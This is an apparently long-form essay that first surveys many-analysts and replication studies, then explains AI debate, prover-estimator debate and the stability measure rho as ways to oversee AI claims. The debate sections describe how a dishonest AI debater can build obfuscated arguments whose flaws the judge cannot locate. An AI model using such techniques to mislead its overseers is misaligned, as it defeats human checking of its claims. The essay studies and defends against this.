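Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for the lightest-skinned, with a median odds ratio of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

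The full range of estimates overstates the disagreement. The highest estimate had a 95 per cent range from 0.11 to 79, so it was almost uninformative, and the next highest was also very imprecise. Twenty-two of the 29 estimates lay between 1.1 and 1.5.

Even so, the choice of analysis seems to have mattered more than chance. One team near the middle reported an odds ratio of 1.31, with a range of 1.10 to 1.56. On a logarithmic scale, that is a standard error of about 0.09. Leaving out the two very imprecise estimates, the other 27 have a standard deviation of about 0.14 on the same scale. If we treat these as independent sources of error, the total is

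√(0.09² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.17,

which widens the team's range to roughly 0.9 to 1.8. Someone who read only that team's paper would conclude that there was clearly a difference. Someone who also allowed for the other ways of doing the analysis would be less sure. The 29 analyses together make a small positive effect look likely, and most of the analysts ended up believing in one, though they did not know its cause.

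Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained why their results differed. However, *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later study of the same type, describes two reanalyses that found partial explanations. One identified four interpretations of the original question. For example, a team that adjusts for playing position is asking whether referees treat defenders with dark skin differently from other defenders, while a team that doesn't is asking about players in general. The other found that results varied less among teams whose methods other analysts trusted more.

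Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions. For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams reported a significant result, and for three others only about 6 per cent did. For the remaining five, between 21 and 37 per cent did, so a reader of a single team's paper could easily have seen only the minority result. Yet the maps of brain activity were highly correlated before the teams applied a significance threshold. Much of the disagreement therefore came from turning similar maps into yes-or-no answers.

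In ecology, *Same data, different analysts* (2025) recruited 174 teams to answer two questions. Nearly all the analysts who studied blue tit nestlings found that they grow less when they have more siblings, but the estimates ranged from almost nothing to a large effect. Analysts who studied whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings found mostly weak effects, some positive and some negative.

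The widest disagreement over conclusions came when Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams had survey data from the same 31 countries and produced 1,253 estimates. A quarter of these were significantly negative, 17 per cent significantly positive, and the rest not significant. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which brought the total to 89. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12. Breznau and colleagues recorded each team's analytical choices, expertise and attitudes, but could not explain 95 per cent of the variation in the estimates.

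Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, replied that the teams had largely agreed that the effect was small. Ninety per cent of the estimates implied that one more unit of immigration changes support by less than 4 per cent of a standard deviation in either direction. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even an effect that small can be statistically significant. They suggested that much of the remaining variation might be ordinary statistical error. Such error could explain differences between teams that used different survey questions, countries or years, but not between teams that ran the same analysis. The conclusion that any effect is small on this scale is therefore quite robust, but a conclusion about its direction is fragile.

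Politics is another possible explanation. In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, published in 2026 as *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams tended to report more positive effects, and anti-immigration teams more negative ones. But Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* and traced the finding to a coding error, which had effectively left out 80 estimates from four teams that all contradicted it.

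These studies each cover only one or a few questions, which the organisers may have chosen because they were hard to settle. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* reviewed such studies in the social sciences and found only three, covering five hypotheses, that reported comparable effect sizes for every analyst. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), another part of SCORE, used a broader sample. For each of 100 studies, at least five analysts reanalysed one claim. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, but 74 per cent reached the same conclusion. Another 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite.

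The Institute for Replication got a similar figure from 110 recent papers in economics and political science. Teams could reproduce the published results from the original data and code about 85 per cent of the time. When they changed the analysis, 72 per cent of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. Changing how the outcome was measured had the largest effect, with 45 per cent of estimates surviving, compared with 64 per cent when teams changed which cases to include. But most papers report several estimates, and every significant result disappeared in only three papers.

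An analyst's choices therefore strongly influence the estimated size of an effect and quite often change whether it is statistically significant. They seldom reverse its direction unless the effect is close to zero.

### Pooled studies and publication bias

A meta-analysis should depend less on any one analyst than a single study does. Reviewers often test this by leaving out each study in turn. There is no settled figure for how often this changes the conclusion, but the number of studies matters. Suppose five equally large studies measure an effect, each with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is 0.5 in one study and 0.1 in the other four. The average is 0.18, which is significant, but without the outlier it is 0.10, which is not. With nineteen studies at 0.1, the average would have been significant with or without the outlier.

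Mistakes in compiling a meta-analysis may not matter much either. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* rechecked a group of meta-analyses on sexual signals, such as bright plumage. It found wrongly copied numbers and missing studies, but correcting these errors rarely changed the interpretation.

Neither check would detect publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish significant results and not others. This bias can make published studies err in the same direction even if the researchers have no contact with one another. Suppose many teams each measure the correlation between two traits in 100 people, and the true correlation is 0.10. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so it must be above 0.196 to be significant and positive. About 17 per cent of the teams get such a result, and their estimates average 0.25. If only these teams publish,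 a meta-analysis will give a correlation of about 0.25, and leaving out any one study will barely change it.

Now suppose the true correlation is zero. Only 2.5 per cent of the teams get a significant positive result, but their estimates average 0.23. The published studies would look almost the same in both cases. A reader could tell the cases apart by the number of unpublished studies, but the literature does not show that number.

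SCORE's median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, as in the first case, but selection probably does not explain the whole fall. The original studies had a median sample size of 206. With samples that size and a true correlation of 0.10, the same selection would produce a published average of about 0.18.

There is good evidence of selection for statistically significant results. Tyner and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were significant. Even if every hypothesis tested were true, studies with an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect would produce significant results only 80 per cent of the time. The Institute for Replication found an unusually large number of published results just past the threshold for significance. Its reanalyses showed no such cluster, though nearly any change of method would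 have blurred one.

Repeating a study avoids this problem if the team commits to publishing the result whatever it is. A pooled result is protected only if its studies were registered in advance. A pooled association can also be real and still mislead people about its cause, as the research on hormones and HDL showed.

### Are the samples typical of science?

None of these projects checked a random sample of scientific findings. SCORE selected 1,500 eligible papers at random, but repeated only the 164 for which it could find a willing team with enough time and money. It also excluded qualitative research and claims of no effect. The cancer project completed 50 of its 193 planned experiments. According to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021), one reason was that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were publicly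 available for only 4 of the 193. The Institute for Replication chose journals that require authors to share data and code. Critics can therefore reasonably object that a success rate of about one half describes the studies that were easy to repeat.

Part of this objection can be checked. Psychology made up 25 per cent of SCORE's eligible papers but 35 per cent of the completed repeats. Weighting each discipline's success rate by its share of the eligible papers raises the overall rate only from 49 to 50 per cent, so the mix of disciplines hardly affected the result.

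The difficulty of repeating a study could matter more. For the true rate among all 1,500 papers to be 80 per cent, about 84 per cent of the papers that nobody repeated would have to hold up. That is consistent with the data, but expensive or awkward studies would have to be far more reliable than the rest. Tyner and colleagues note that it is just as easy to think of reasons they would be less reliable.

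Some kinds of selection probably make the results look too good. The Institute for Replication describes its own reproducibility rate as a possible upper bound, because the journals it covers enforce their rules on sharing data. More experienced teams also found fewer robust results, which suggests that less experienced teams missed some problems. Selection that would make the results look too bad seems to have been limited, as only 4 per cent of teams said they had picked a paper because they doubted it.

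The choice of which studies to repeat clearly affects the success rate. Errington, Mathur and colleagues cite a review of 307 repeats in psychology, including large collaborations across many laboratories, in which 64 per cent were successful, a much higher rate than for the original 100 studies. Even so, several projects with different samples found that a large share of recent positive findings in social science and cancer biology did not hold up, and nobody has identified a form of selection that would explain this result. The projects did not measure success rates for chemistry, geology or most of physics.

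A low success rate in independent checks does not always mean the research was bad. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory work on cancer to a diagnostic test that picks out ideas for clinical trials. They think too many of the findings it currently picks out do not hold up, but that judging it fairly also requires knowing how often it detects real effects. A field that tries many unlikely ideas will produce more false leads, which do little harm if people treat them as tentative.

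### Where support is plentiful and where it is thin

Fields differ less than one might expect. In SCORE, the success rate ranged from 43 per cent for economics to 63 per cent for education, but only 13 papers were on education, and chance could easily produce a spread that wide. In the Institute for Replication's sample, political science was slightly more robust than economics, at 78 per cent compared with 71 per cent.

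The kind of claim seems to matter more. A single recent finding has roughly an even chance of holding up when tested with new data, at least in the fields these projects sampled. If a conclusion depends on three such findings, and they hold or fail independently, the chance that all three hold is about one in eight. A pooled effect is less vulnerable to errors in any one study, but errors that the studies share can still distort it.

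Long-established results with several kinds of support are probably much more reliable, but the large projects don't show how much more, because they sampled recent papers. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* provides some indirect evidence. In that study, 38 groups of researchers analysed the same recordings of brain activity made with infrared light, and they agreed more about hypotheses that earlier research strongly supported than about those with weak or inconsistent support. For one of the strongly supported hypotheses, though, only 58 per cent of the groups found support. Famous results don't provide a fair success rate either, because those that failed are often no longer in textbooks.

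Independent support tends to build up when researchers can estimate the same quantity in different ways and other work depends on an accurate value, as with the speed of light and climate sensitivity. Most claims that appear in a single paper have little independent support. The paper may report a dozen estimates that agree, but they usually come from the same people or animals and share any fault in how the researchers chose or measured them. Support is also thin where experiments cost too much to repeat or where only one set of historical data exists. The immigration question depended on at most five rounds of surveys from 31 countries, and another thousand analyses of those surveys would not add a second source of evidence.

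## What does prover-estimator debate require of an argument?

Repeating studies with new data is slow even for a project as large as SCORE, and AI systems can now produce claims much faster than people can check them this way. AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to reduce the work of checking. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a person judges only a small part of the argument.

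Suppose one AI has written a long program, and a second AI objects that one of the functions returns the wrong value. The first replies that the function relies on a standard library, and the second objects that the installed version behaves differently. A person can look up the version without reading the program. If developers reward whichever AI wins, each should learn to give answers it can defend.

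In recursive debate, one AI divides its claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left. If the original claim is false and the division is valid, at least one subclaim must be false. An opponent that can always find a false subclaim will end up showing the judge an obvious mistake.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

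Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, the 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and RSA encryption depends on such factors being very hard to find. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these subclaims is false. But if the honest debater could always tell which side of X held the smaller factor, it could find that factor in about a thousand halvings and break the encryption. So the honest debater has to guess, and after a few wrong guesses the debate reaches a range that contains no factor.

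The honest debater could argue instead that the quick test classifies the number as composite, and that every number it classifies this way is composite. The second claim needs a mathematical proof with several steps. A dishonest opponent can reply that one of those steps must be wrong but that it isn't sure which. Every step of the honest argument will pass a judge's check, but so will almost every step of the dishonest one.

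Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, since a judge might notice that checking a proof is much easier than factoring. They worried more about physics questions, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has usually assumed several false things without knowing which ones.

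### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gives the second AI an easier job. It no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate goes like this:

1. One AI, the prover, answers the question. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
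2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then divides the claim into subclaims, with a rule by which their answers settle the claim.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the claim from the one the estimator gave before, and the prover predicted the direction of the difference, the prover earns a reward proportional to the difference. If it predicted the wrong direction, it pays.
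5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. After d such rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and the prover is paid for any error in the estimator's probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger when the estimator's first probability is closer to the prover's answer. The rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so that the estimator loses more if caught late than it could have gained by lying early.

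Suppose the factor is 4 and there are two rounds of division. The starting reward is 1/64, the payoffs in the two rounds are multiplied by 1/16 and 1/4, and the payoff after the human judgement counts in full. The claim is true, but the estimator gives it a 20 per cent chance. This lie saves the estimator 80 per cent of the starting reward, or 0.0125. If it then gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, those probabilities imply that the claim is certain, and the prover earns 0.8/16, or 0.05.

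To avoid that penalty, the estimator has to understate some of the subclaims too. Suppose the argument is built so that an error of 0.8 in the claim requires an error of at least 0.2 in some subclaim, and the prover chooses that subclaim. If the estimator is honest in the next round, it loses 0.2/4, which is again 0.05. If it keeps lying, some smaller subclaim must be wrong by at least 0.05, and the person who judges that subclaim will expose the error, which is penalized at the full rate. Wherever the lie ends, the estimator loses at least 0.05, four times what it gained by lying.

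A dishonest prover does badly for a different reason. Suppose it divides the possible range of the smaller factor of RSA-2048 into ten intervals and claims that each is empty. The estimator knows that exactly one claim is false but not which, so it gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which is false either. If it picks an interval and says that 90 per cent is too low, it will gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can do the same in later rounds, spreading its doubt over ever smaller intervals.

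The soundness proof shows that, for any prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities contain no error that the prover could exploit on average. This estimator needs only a limited amount of extra computation. It can be constructed in principle by repeatedly finding and correcting patterns of errors that the prover could exploit. Each correction requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could run this construction in practice. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find one. The estimator must also be able to draw on the prover's abilities. In a discussion with readers of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving accepts that a much stronger prover could hide a flaw it knows about.

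### Why a true argument can lose

The same strategy works against some honest provers. Suppose a true claim rests on ten subclaims that must all be true, and each of those rests on ten more. The estimator rates the main claim as certainly false on the grounds that exactly one of the ten subclaims is wrong, and gives each a 10 per cent chance of being the wrong one. The prover correctly rates all ten as true and picks one. The estimator then attributes that subclaim's 10 per cent risk to its own ten parts, at 1 per cent each. Its probabilities are consistent in every round. When a person finally judges one of the smallest subclaims to be true, the estimator loses only 0.01, because it had given that subclaim a 99 per cent chance of being true.

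With the rewards used above, an honest estimator would have lost 1/64, or about 0.016, so it does better by lying. With five rounds instead of two, the honest prover would get 0.00001 instead of about 0.00024. A prover that always lies can also be held to an average reward close to zero, so the rewards hardly distinguish it from an honest prover.

The protocol therefore rejects arguments of this type whether they are true or false. This deprives an honest prover of a reward it deserved, but it makes no difference to a dishonest one, because the proof that a prover gains nothing by lying doesn't depend on how the argument is built. This is why Brown-Cohen and Irving say that the protocol needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. If a true answer has no stable argument, people fail to learn it but are not misled into accepting a false one.

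### A number for stability

The 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* measures how sensitive an argument is with a number, ρ. Start from the correct answers to all the subclaims, and let the estimator's probability for each one be wrong by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that these estimates imply for the main claim is then wrong by at most

ρ × ε.

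The limit applies to each subclaim's overall probability, so the estimator may correlate its errors in whatever way most harms the argument. The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument.

If q subclaims are all true and all needed, the worst case is the one above. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability ε of being wrong and assumes that no two are wrong together. The main claim is then wrong with probability qε, so ρ = q. If the errors were independent, the main claim would be wrong slightly less often, because some errors would occur together. With ten subclaims and an ε of 5 per cent, it would be wrong about 40 per cent of the time if the errors were independent, and 50 per cent if they never coincided.

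Now suppose that a majority decides. In the revision's example, a drug works if most of the studies in the literature support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, the estimator has to suppose that at least a sixth of all the studies are wrongly counted as favourable, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If each favourable study has a probability ε of being wrongly counted, then on average a fraction ε of them are. A quarter of them can therefore be wrong at once with probability at most 4ε. More generally, if a fraction f of a large number of studies is favourable,

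ρ = f/(f − ½).

This gives 2 when all the studies are favourable, 4 when two thirds are, and 11 when 55 per cent are. In a close vote, the exact number of studies also matters. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers 99 papers, of which 50 support a claim. One mistake about any of the 50 would reverse the result, so ρ = 50.

If any one true subclaim is enough to establish the main claim, ρ depends on whether the main claim is true. When it is true, the estimator can overturn it only by supposing that every true subclaim is false at once. That can happen with probability at most ε, so ρ = 1. When the main claim is false, every subclaim is false, and a mistake about any of them would make the main claim appear true, so ρ = q. The claim that some drug in a list of ten causes liver damage is therefore easier to defend than the claim that none of them does.

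An honest prover with a ρ-stable argument can count on an average reward of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, if the protocol uses ρ as the factor by which rewards grow. Here are the guaranteed rewards for three rounds of division:

| Argument | ρ | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any one subclaim is enough, and at least one is true | 1 | 1 |
| A majority decides, and all are favourable | 2 | 1/16 |
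| A majority decides, and two thirds are favourable | 4 | 1/256 |
| All ten subclaims are needed, and all are true | 10 | 1/10,000 |
| A majority decides, and 55 per cent are favourable | 11 | 1/14,641 |
| A majority decides, and 50 of 99 are favourable | 50 | 1/6,250,000 |

Each row assumes that the argument has the same ρ at every level. Developers could accept arguments in which every step must hold by setting the factor at 10, but the difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers would then be so small that training would need a very large number of debates to detect it. A literature split 55 to 45 is slightly worse than a chain of ten steps, even though it may contain hundreds of studies.

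### The price of another line of evidence

Adding subclaims also makes the estimator's job harder. It has to give a probability to every combination of answers, and q yes-or-no subclaims have 2^q combinations. The revised proof bounds the estimator's computation by a quantity that grows as

q × 2^(3q).

Each further subclaim therefore multiplies the bound by slightly more than 8. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three subclaims, about 33,000 for five, a billion for ten, and 10^18 for twenty. For the 99 papers it would be more than 10^89. The estimator's remaining errors must also be small compared with the honest prover's reward, and its computation grows with the square of the accuracy required. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, this adds a factor of at least 256², or about 65,000.

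A prover could keep q small by putting the papers into groups, but the majority of group results can differ from the majority of all the papers. Suppose five of nine papers are favourable, and three groups of three contain three, one and one of them. Two of the three groups then have unfavourable majorities, even though most of the papers are favourable. The prover would need some other division that preserves the overall count.

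Li and colleagues avoid most of this burden with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover lists its subclaims and says which are true. The opponent calculates ρ from the rule and those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the result, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the drug example, the opponent picks with equal probability among the studies the prover counts as favourable. If the prover says 66 of 99 are favourable but a majority are not, at least 17 of the 66 must be false, so the opponent has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one.

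If the prover lies about the top-level claim, the chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds, this is 1 in 64, and about 290 repetitions would catch the lie 99 per cent of the time. Checking everything in three levels of 99 papers would take nearly a million judgements. The opponent never has to estimate whether a subclaim is true, so it also doesn't need to match the prover's knowledge. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average over many questions as in prover-estimator debate.

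### Independent evidence and the 2026 correction

The 2025 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* required more of an argument, because errors had to shrink at every level. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's illustration, an estimator that gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true should give the main claim about 95 per cent, which would mean a ρ of one half.

The same version proposed meeting this demand with majority voting, which von Neumann had used with unreliable components. An argument eventually comes down to questions that people can answer, though sometimes wrongly. Suppose that each such question has s others that bear on it, and that each of those is very likely to be answered correctly, whatever the answers to the rest. The prover can then replace each original question with a majority vote over its s substitutes. The paper proved that a stable argument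 exists if s is large enough, though the required s grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The individual substitutes don't have to be very reliable, because a majority over a larger group can replace an answer that is right two thirds of the time.

The theorem depended on the lines of evidence being independent, and the protocol had no way to check that they were. Asking people more questions doesn't reveal whether their answers share an error, just as the counts didn't reveal whether the chemist's two tests shared one. A shared error could undermine safety as well as usefulness, because the majority answer to the substitutes could differ from the answer to the original question, and a prover could win by defending the majority answer. Safety therefore required independence when a prover used voting to obtain stability, even though it did not require stability itself.

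The July 2026 revision reports an error in the main theorem that came from the earlier version's definition of stability. The old definition limited the estimator's error about each subclaim given any answers to the earlier subclaims. The new definition limits only the error in each subclaim's marginal probability, which is its probability averaged over what may be true of the other subclaims.

An example with three lines of evidence shows how much this matters. All three are true, a majority decides, and the estimator may doubt each by at most 10 per cent. Under the old definition, the failure of one line can't increase the estimator's doubt about another, so the majority fails at most 2.8 per cent of the time. Under the new definition, the estimator may suppose that each of the three possible pairs fails together 5 per cent of the time. Each line belongs to two pairs, so it still fails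 10 per cent of the time, but the majority fails 15 per cent of the time, 1.5 times as often as a single line.

An honest prover has to beat estimators that connect their errors like this. An estimator that says the second line is probably false whenever the first is makes a large mistake, but the mistake comes up only in the few debates where the first line is assumed to have failed, so the prover's average reward for it across all debates is small.

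The revised paper therefore allows ρ to exceed 1 and omits the theorem about independent evidence. No amount of evidence could bring ρ below 1 under the new definition, because an estimator can always suppose that, with probability ε, all the true lines of evidence fail together. The same blind spot limited the chemist's tests, but here the estimator only has to allege it.

For the same reason, parallel chains help much less than Wimsatt's formulas suggest. A ten-step chain has a ρ of 10. If there are five such chains and any one is enough, the estimator can assign probability ε to the first step failing in all five chains, ε to the second step failing in all five, and so on. Every step then fails with probability ε, and the conclusion fails with probability 10ε, as with one chain. If a majority of the chains must hold, ρ rises to about 17.

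Redundancy still lets a conclusion survive when some lines of evidence are false, and it keeps ρ from growing with the amount of evidence. A two-thirds majority has a ρ of about 4 whether there are 99 papers or 9,900, whereas an argument that depended on every paper would have a ρ of 99 or 9,900. But a prover can't repair a long chain of steps just by adding more chains beside it, and needs an argument with fewer essential steps.

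### Could a better protocol do without stability?

Li and colleagues prove that better rules would not help much as long as human judgement is a black box, meaning that the debaters can put questions to people but cannot inspect how people reach their answers. Suppose every division in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the questions at the bottom are different. To tell whether the main claim is true, a judge helped by an honest opponent then needs a number of answers that grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the judge needs at least 52 answers to be right at least 90 per cent of the time. Their own protocol comes close to this limit, so any large improvement would have to come from knowing more about human judgement.

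A method without a second debater has a similar limit. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have a single AI prove to a checker that it has correctly carried out a long computation that relies on many human judgements. Their method works if changing a small fraction of those judgements would not change the result. The checker can then test a sample, because any set of errors large enough to change the result is likely to show up in it. If the result depends on every judgement, the checker has to test them all, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind works for every computation.

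They also found an exception. If the answers to all possible questions follow a simple enough algebraic formula, the checker needs to look up only one answer, even when the computation is unstable. They suggest this could apply to a database, which one can rewrite in that form. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could rewrite human judgement this way, since it would require something like reading the code that produces it.

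### What stability leaves out

An honest prover also has to know the answers to its subclaims. The 2025 paper calls this A-provability, where A is the set of strategies available to the prover. Without this condition, stability would be easy to get but of little use. In a discussion of the protocol, Irving points out that one can rewrite a problem using algebra over a finite number system so that there are always many independent pieces of evidence for the answer. But the rewritten subclaims may be far too hard for the prover to answer, and then it can't tell where the estimator is wrong.

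The subclaims must also bear on the claim they are meant to support, and an AI doesn't learn this automatically. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text. The provers' subclaims drifted from the original claims, and the smallest estimator was right only about 60 per cent of the time, with no clear improvement. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. These models were far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, and the debates were short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment therefore shows that the rewards alone did not teach weak models to argue coherently, but it didn't test whether the protocol defeats obfuscation.

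Finally, the rule that connects the subclaims to the main claim has to be right, and a low ρ is not evidence that it is. Suppose a prover had argued in 1995 that hormones protect women of all ages from heart disease, on the grounds that most observational studies had found a lower risk among women who took them. If each subclaim is only that a certain study found a lower risk, nearly all of them are true and easy to check. The ρ of the vote would be close to 2, the lowest value a large majority vote can have, and the prover would win with a conclusion that the later trial contradicted.

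The prover would do worse if each subclaim had to say that the study was correct as well as favourable, as in Li and colleagues' example. An opponent could then pick almost any study and object that the women who took hormones were healthier to begin with. A shared error is easy to expose in a debate if someone knows about it, but the prover still wins if neither the debaters nor the judge suspect it.

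## Do scientific questions supply such arguments?

In the July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and his colleagues hope that problems fall into two broad classes. Some are delicate, like mathematical proofs, where one bad step ruins everything that depends on it. Others are settled by a large amount of noisy evidence, with no single piece mattering much. They hope that most empirical science is of this second kind. This division would be convenient because a computer can check a formal proof line by line without any debate, but can't check a claim about a drug that way.

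The 2025 version of the paper gave one reason to think that stability suits science. People who pool studies already test their conclusions by leaving out each study in turn. A simple rule shows how much it means to pass this test. Suppose that q subclaims support a conclusion, and that at least k of them would have to be wrong before it changed. Then

ρ ≤ q/k.

The estimator can give each of the q subclaims a probability of up to ε of being false, so the expected number of false subclaims is at most qε. The conclusion can fail only if at least k subclaims are false together, so the estimator can give it a probability of at most qε/k of being wrong. If each subclaim is that a certain study belongs in the pool, passing the test shows only that k is at least 2. With twenty studies, ρ could still be as high as 10, which is no better than a chain of ten steps.

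### Five trials with four conditions each

Suppose people would accept that a drug relieves migraine if most of five favourable trials were sound. A trial is sound if and only if the researchers assigned patients to the drug at random, the patients did not know whether they were getting it, few dropped out, and the researchers reported the outcome they had planned to measure.

If all five trials are sound, twenty conditions hold. To overturn the conclusion, the estimator has to suppose that at least three trials are unsound, and one broken condition is enough for each. So q is 20, k is 3, and

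ρ = 20/3 ≈ 6.7.

The rule gives only an upper limit, but here the estimator can reach it by spreading its doubt evenly over sets of three conditions from three different trials. The limit is the doubt allowed for each condition, multiplied by 5/3 for the vote among the trials and by 4 for the conditions within each trial. If the estimator may doubt each condition by 1 per cent, it can make the conclusion at most 6.7 per cent doubtful. It could reach 20 per cent if the conclusion rested on a single argument that needed all twenty steps.

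Small changes to the example show what matters most:

| What is true | Fewest conditions that would overturn the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All five trials are sound | 3 of 20 | 6.7 |
| Four of the five are sound | 2 of 16 | 8 |
| Three of the five are sound | 1 of 12 | 12 |
| All five are sound, with ten conditions each | 3 of 50 | 16.7 |
| All of 99 trials are sound, with four conditions each | 50 of 396 | 7.9 |
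| A single argument needs all of twenty steps | 1 of 20 | 20 |

Going from five trials to 99 doesn't lower ρ. When the trials all agree, the vote among them contributes a factor between 1 and 2 to ρ, and the rest comes from the conditions inside each trial. Much of science has this structure, with redundancy between lines of evidence and a chain of conditions within each line. Perrin's count of resin grains needed grains of equal size, a correct radius and a gas law that held for visible specks. A mistake about any of these would have spoiled that value of Avogadro's constant, but a dozen other values would have remained. A field whose studies each depend on a long series of delicate steps could have unstable arguments no matter how many studies it has.

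An honest prover may also have to admit that many of the favourable studies are wrong, since only about half of the findings in the largest replication project held up. If 80 of 99 favourable studies are right, the vote has a ρ of 2.6. If only 55 are right, it has a ρ of 9.2. Neither figure counts the conditions inside each study.

The claim that the evidence is inadequate is easier to defend, because a critic needs only one broken condition to disqualify a trial. If each of the five trials breaks one condition, the estimator has to suppose that at least three of those failures did not happen, so ρ is 5/3. But a critic who wins this debate has shown only that the trials don't establish the drug's benefit, not that the drug doesn't work.

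In the simpler protocol that Li and colleagues proposed, the opponent would pick a trial at random and then one of its four conditions. If the prover says that all five trials are sound when most are not, at least three of them break a condition, so the opponent has at least a 3/5 × 1/4 chance, or 15 per cent, of finding a false one. Catching the lie 99 per cent of the time would take 29 debates, so checking all twenty conditions would be quicker. With 99 trials, 35 debates could replace 396 checks, so debate saves work only when the literature is large.

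### A stable argument can have a false conclusion

As in the imagined 1995 debate about hormones, true subclaims and a low ρ don't guarantee a true conclusion. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that their rule for combining subclaims gives the right answer to the main claim whenever the answers to the subclaims are right, and that people can easily check that it does. People can check this when the main claim is that a calculation is correct and the subclaims are that each half is correct. But when the rule is that a drug works if most of the sound trials favour it, checking the rule means deciding whether the trials could all be wrong together.

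Redundancy makes an argument stable whether or not the lines of evidence are independent, because the definition of ρ already lets the estimator correlate its errors in the most damaging way. But how likely the conclusion is to be true depends on how errors in the evidence itself are correlated. Suppose that even a sound trial points the wrong way 10 per cent of the time. The chance that most of the five trials point the wrong way is then 0.9 per cent if they err independently and 10 per cent if they always err together, though ρ is 6.7 in both cases.

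For example, all five migraine trials might have used the same questionnaire, which counts drowsiness as relief. If the drug makes people drowsy, all five will find a benefit, even if it does nothing for migraine. All twenty conditions are still true, the argument is as stable as before, and a prover that honestly believes the conclusion will win with it.

If somebody doubts that the questionnaire measures pain, the prover can add the subclaim that it does. The argument then needs this subclaim as well as a majority of the trials. When an argument needs two separate parts, its ρ is the sum of theirs, because the estimator can divide its doubt between them without having to doubt both at once. Here ρ rises from 6.7 to 7.7. This increase is small, and the subclaim makes a possible shared error explicit, which suggests that an honest prover should list the assumptions its lines of evidence have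 in common. However, each extra assumption adds at least 1 to ρ, and more if it needs a long argument of its own, and the prover can list only the assumptions it has noticed.

Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence can accurately say whether their truth is independent. They leave open how often people can find independent evidence in practice. The debaters could argue about independence too, but that argument would also need evidence, and the pieces of that evidence might share an error.

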